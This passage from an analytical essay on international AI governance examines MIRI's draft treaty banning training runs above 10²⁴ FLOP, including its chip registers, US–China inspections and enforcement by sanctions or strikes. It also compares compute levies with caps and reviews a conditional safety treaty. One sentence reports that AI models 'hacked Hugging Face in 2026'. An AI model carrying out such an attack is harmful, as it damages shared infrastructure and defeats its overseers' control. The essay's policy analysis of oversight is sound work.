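If the founders were mostly rich countries, they would write the standards and everyone else would have to meet them to keep trading. Cheaper compliance would not give poorer countries a say in those standards. Trager and colleagues want board seats for technical experts, civil society and countries without frontier developers. Those seats would matter most when the board set the threshold for licences or decided how long a country had to correct its failings before losing its certificate.

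Poorer countries might also want something in return for joining. Belfield describes French proposals for a €500 million international fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. The imagined run would contribute $7.2 million at 1% of its computing cost. Raising €500 million a year from such contributions alone would require about 70 to 80 runs of that size annually, depending on the exchange rate.

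## A draft treaty to halt the largest training runs

Belfield's agency and the certification plan would both let developers keep training frontier models under supervision. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty that would stop this training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the compute of the hypothetical 100-day run.

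### Two governments in charge

Article I forbids members from developing artificial superintelligence or letting anyone under their jurisdiction develop it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test a model for this ability, so the article also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. The halt could last for decades, until researchers know how to make such systems safe.

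Any country could join, but the United States and China would run the coalition. Under Article III, they would be the first members of an Executive Council that could act only by consensus. Below the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and propose new thresholds. Either government could veto the Body's decisions. In an emergency, the Body's director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

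Other members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but under Article XIV the Council decides. Because only two governments would have to agree, the coalition could update a compute threshold much faster than most treaty bodies could. However, countries such as Germany or India would have to accept limits on their developers without a vote on them. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to join anyway, partly because of American and Chinese influence and partly because countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips.

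Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and would need a special arrangement because of its disputed status. It already accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the NPT, under an agreement with the Agency and the United States. The proposal suggests a similar arrangement for AI.

### Limits on training and chips

| Training run | Rule in Articles II and IV |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or permission |
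| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Declaration, permission and monitoring |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban |

These limits are far below the compute used to train frontier models. Llama 3.1 used 38 times as much compute as the draft normally allows for a new model. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms will make future models of the same size more capable.

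Article V requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can reach. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a forbidden training run on a small undeclared cluster would be impractical. Companies could keep their chips, but a company with a small cluster might have to move it to a larger data centre and use it remotely. Under Article VII, chips must stay off if inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing.

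Each government would have 120 days to find these clusters, bring them into declared facilities and send the technical body a register of every chip's location, type and serial number. The government would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic, since the paper's own timetable allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips. But under that timetable, governments would find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those of more than 1,000 by the tenth, which would cover most of the world's AI chips.

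### One run under the draft

The draft bans the hypothetical run of 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP regardless of the safeguards its developer offers. If the developer instead trained a new general-purpose model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the run would take about two weeks on 1,000 chips and cost about $700,000.

Before training starts, the developer's government must report the run to the technical body, with all the code, all the training data and an estimate of the compute. Staff of the technical body can examine the data at the data centre under supervision, and they can refuse the run if they don't get enough access. They also approve in advance the small changes that the developer may make during training.

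American and Chinese inspectors then go to the data centre and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors must give written permission, and either side can refuse or demand changes. Article IV sets no deadline for an answer and gives the developer no right of appeal, though the developer's government could take the dispute to the Council.

If both sides agree, training begins. The technical body can ask for saved versions of the model and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities or behaviour. It may also test the finished model under Article XIII, partly to learn whether the thresholds are still low enough.

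This review is much more intrusive than a chemical inspection, where a country can reject individual inspectors. Article X also requires the technical body to share everything it learns with both the American and Chinese governments. Inspectors may not take data away, but a developer in Texas would still have to show its code to Chinese officials. The authors acknowledge the risk of leaks. The secrets would probably be worth less than they are today, because a developer could use a stolen method in a large run only if it was on the approved list.

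### One suspected violation

Suppose American intelligence finds signs of an undeclared data centre with 20,000 chips in a member state outside the Council. Under Article XI, the United States can ask that state's government for an explanation. The government must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the answer is unconvincing, the United States can ask the Council for a challenge inspection under Article X. Once the Council agrees, the suspected government has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and officials from another member can search anyone who leaves the site in the meantime. Both governments have to approve the inspectors.

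At the speed assumed earlier, 20,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours, just before the first deadline. They would need about two years to match the hypothetical run. The procedure is therefore fast enough to stop a secret frontier model but not one trained with compute just above the limit.

If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Article XII lets individual members take these actions, which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacking state must try to limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and stop once the threat has gone. It may not use the attack to take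 territory or overthrow a government.

A member can attack without the Council's permission. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

The consensus rule also weakens inspections. If China suspected a secret American data centre, the United States could veto the inspection, because the draft does not exclude the accused from the vote. At the OPCW, by contrast, stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters vote. The draft relies instead on the two powers to watch each other. Article X forbids members to hide violations from one another's satellites and has them offer asylum to whistleblowers. These provisions might well expose the data centre, but the United States could also veto any measure by the Council, so China could respond only with its own sanctions or force.

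Countries outside the agreement would face many of the same measures. Under Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines, and Article XII allows military strikes against them as a last resort. Scher and colleagues base the strike provision on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and a government that had only trained a model would deny having carried one out. Members promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but that promise does not bind a non-member that is attacked.

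A country that left the agreement would not regain its freedom to train large models. Article XV requires a year's notice, during which the country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still be open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence. These rules are meant to prevent a withdrawal like North Korea's from the NPT, but they would depend on the departing government's cooperation, which North Korea did not give.

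### A cap compared with a levy

The draft treaty does not charge developers. Under Article III, the members of the Executive Council fund the coalition through assessed contributions, on a scale they set themselves. At first, the United States and China would pay for everything, and either could block the budget. Some chip owners might receive money, since the paper suggests that governments could buy chips or subsidise electricity to persuade owners to move their chips into monitored buildings.

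A levy would raise little under a cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP. At $100,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest ordinary run would owe $100,000, so an overseer that needed $100 million a year would have to charge for a thousand such runs annually.

A levy sets a price on training and lets developers decide how much to do, whereas a cap limits the amount directly. If a developer expects the hypothetical run, which costs $720 million in computing, to earn $1 billion, a levy would have to exceed $280 million, or about $540,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP, to make the run unprofitable. If the developer expects $5 billion, the levy would have to exceed about $8.2 million per 10²⁴ FLOP. The overseer does not know what the developer expects, and a government that wanted the model for military reasons might pay almost any price, so a levy might not stop the run, while a cap would forbid it regardless of its expected value.

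Under the levy, a developer can still go ahead with a run worth far more than it costs, and the revenue can pay for inspectors. A cap forbids valuable runs along with worthless ones and gives developers no reason to train less below the limit. A cap also makes cheating more tempting. A developer that expected $5 billion would gain about $4.3 billion by secretly carrying out a forbidden run, but only $52 million by evading the levy in the earlier example.

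A levy is probably better than a cap if danger rises gradually with compute, because setting the rate somewhat wrong does limited damage. But if one model beyond some unknown size could kill everyone, no developer should be able to buy permission to train it. Scher and colleagues fear such an irreversible catastrophe, so a cap on each run follows from their view of the danger. The tradable permits described earlier would not be enough, because one rich company could use most of them on a single enormous run.

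### Objections and replies

The draft would centralise AI chips, monitor training and track researchers, all of which could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, as few as one to ten people might be in charge of it. They suggest narrow legal powers and more transparency to prevent abuse. This is a reasonable answer to someone who prefers an unregulated race, but a less convincing argument for this draft over milder treaties, which would also restrain companies without giving two governments control over everyone else's training.

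The authors also admit that a halt would forgo useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead in AI. They reply that people could still use existing models and train specialised ones, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

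Existing models may not be safe to keep using either. In August 2025, the authors thought the models then available did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. But a treaty adopted now would probably let companies keep running the models that hacked Hugging Face in 2026. The authors accept that controls on training alone are not enough once models are dangerous to use.

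Military enforcement might work against a small country, but between the United States and China it could lead to nuclear war. The paper argues that states will use force against a mortal threat with or without a treaty, and that written conditions on the use of force make abuse less likely. It cites the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, though those strikes also ended much of the inspection work there. The two countries could instead install kill switches in each other's data centres. This would avoid missile strikes, but each government would have to trust the other not to use its switch in an unrelated dispute.

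Better algorithms would erode these limits as well. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues suggests, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match today's hypothetical run within six years. Keeping the same protection would require lowering the limit of 16 unmonitored chips to about five after one year and to less than one within three years. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong.

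Their solution is to ban the research as well. Article VIII restricts work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, and Article IX requires governments to punish researchers who break the rules. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, so governments could keep track of many of them. But they concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a completely different approach to AI. A ban in the United States would also raise a free-speech question that the courts have never settled, even for privately developed nuclear secrets.

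Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not ready to sign, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. The Hugging Face attack came two months later but did not lead to a halt. In September, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning.

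The draft treaty describes a gradual path to adoption, starting with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by secure communication channels and advance notice of major training runs. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps.

### A pause only when safeguards fail

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023. Their thresholds for regulating a model range from 10²¹ FLOP, in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), to 10²⁵ FLOP. The paper also proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in which crossing a threshold leads to an examination instead of a ban.

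AI safety institutes would choose the threshold and test each model above it at intervals during development. They could also require the developer to prove that the risks were below a set level. If they found an unacceptable risk, member countries would have to ensure that development paused. Approved private auditors could check the company's security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and both the United States and China would need to join.

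Under this treaty, the developer could start the hypothetical run and finish it if the model kept passing its tests. The public would lose the benefits only of models that looked dangerous. But the tests are not yet reliable enough. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a prompt can significantly change a model's results, and that Britain's institute does not regard its evaluations as proof that a system is safe. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so a developer that waits for a failed test before stopping may already have trained a dangerous model.

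The conditional treaty is also unclear about what happens when tests are inconclusive. It calls for the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but requires a pause only if they determine that it does. Negotiators would have to decide whether training could continue while the institutes are unsure. Under the MIRI draft, a doubtful American or Chinese inspector could stop a run by refusing to sign.
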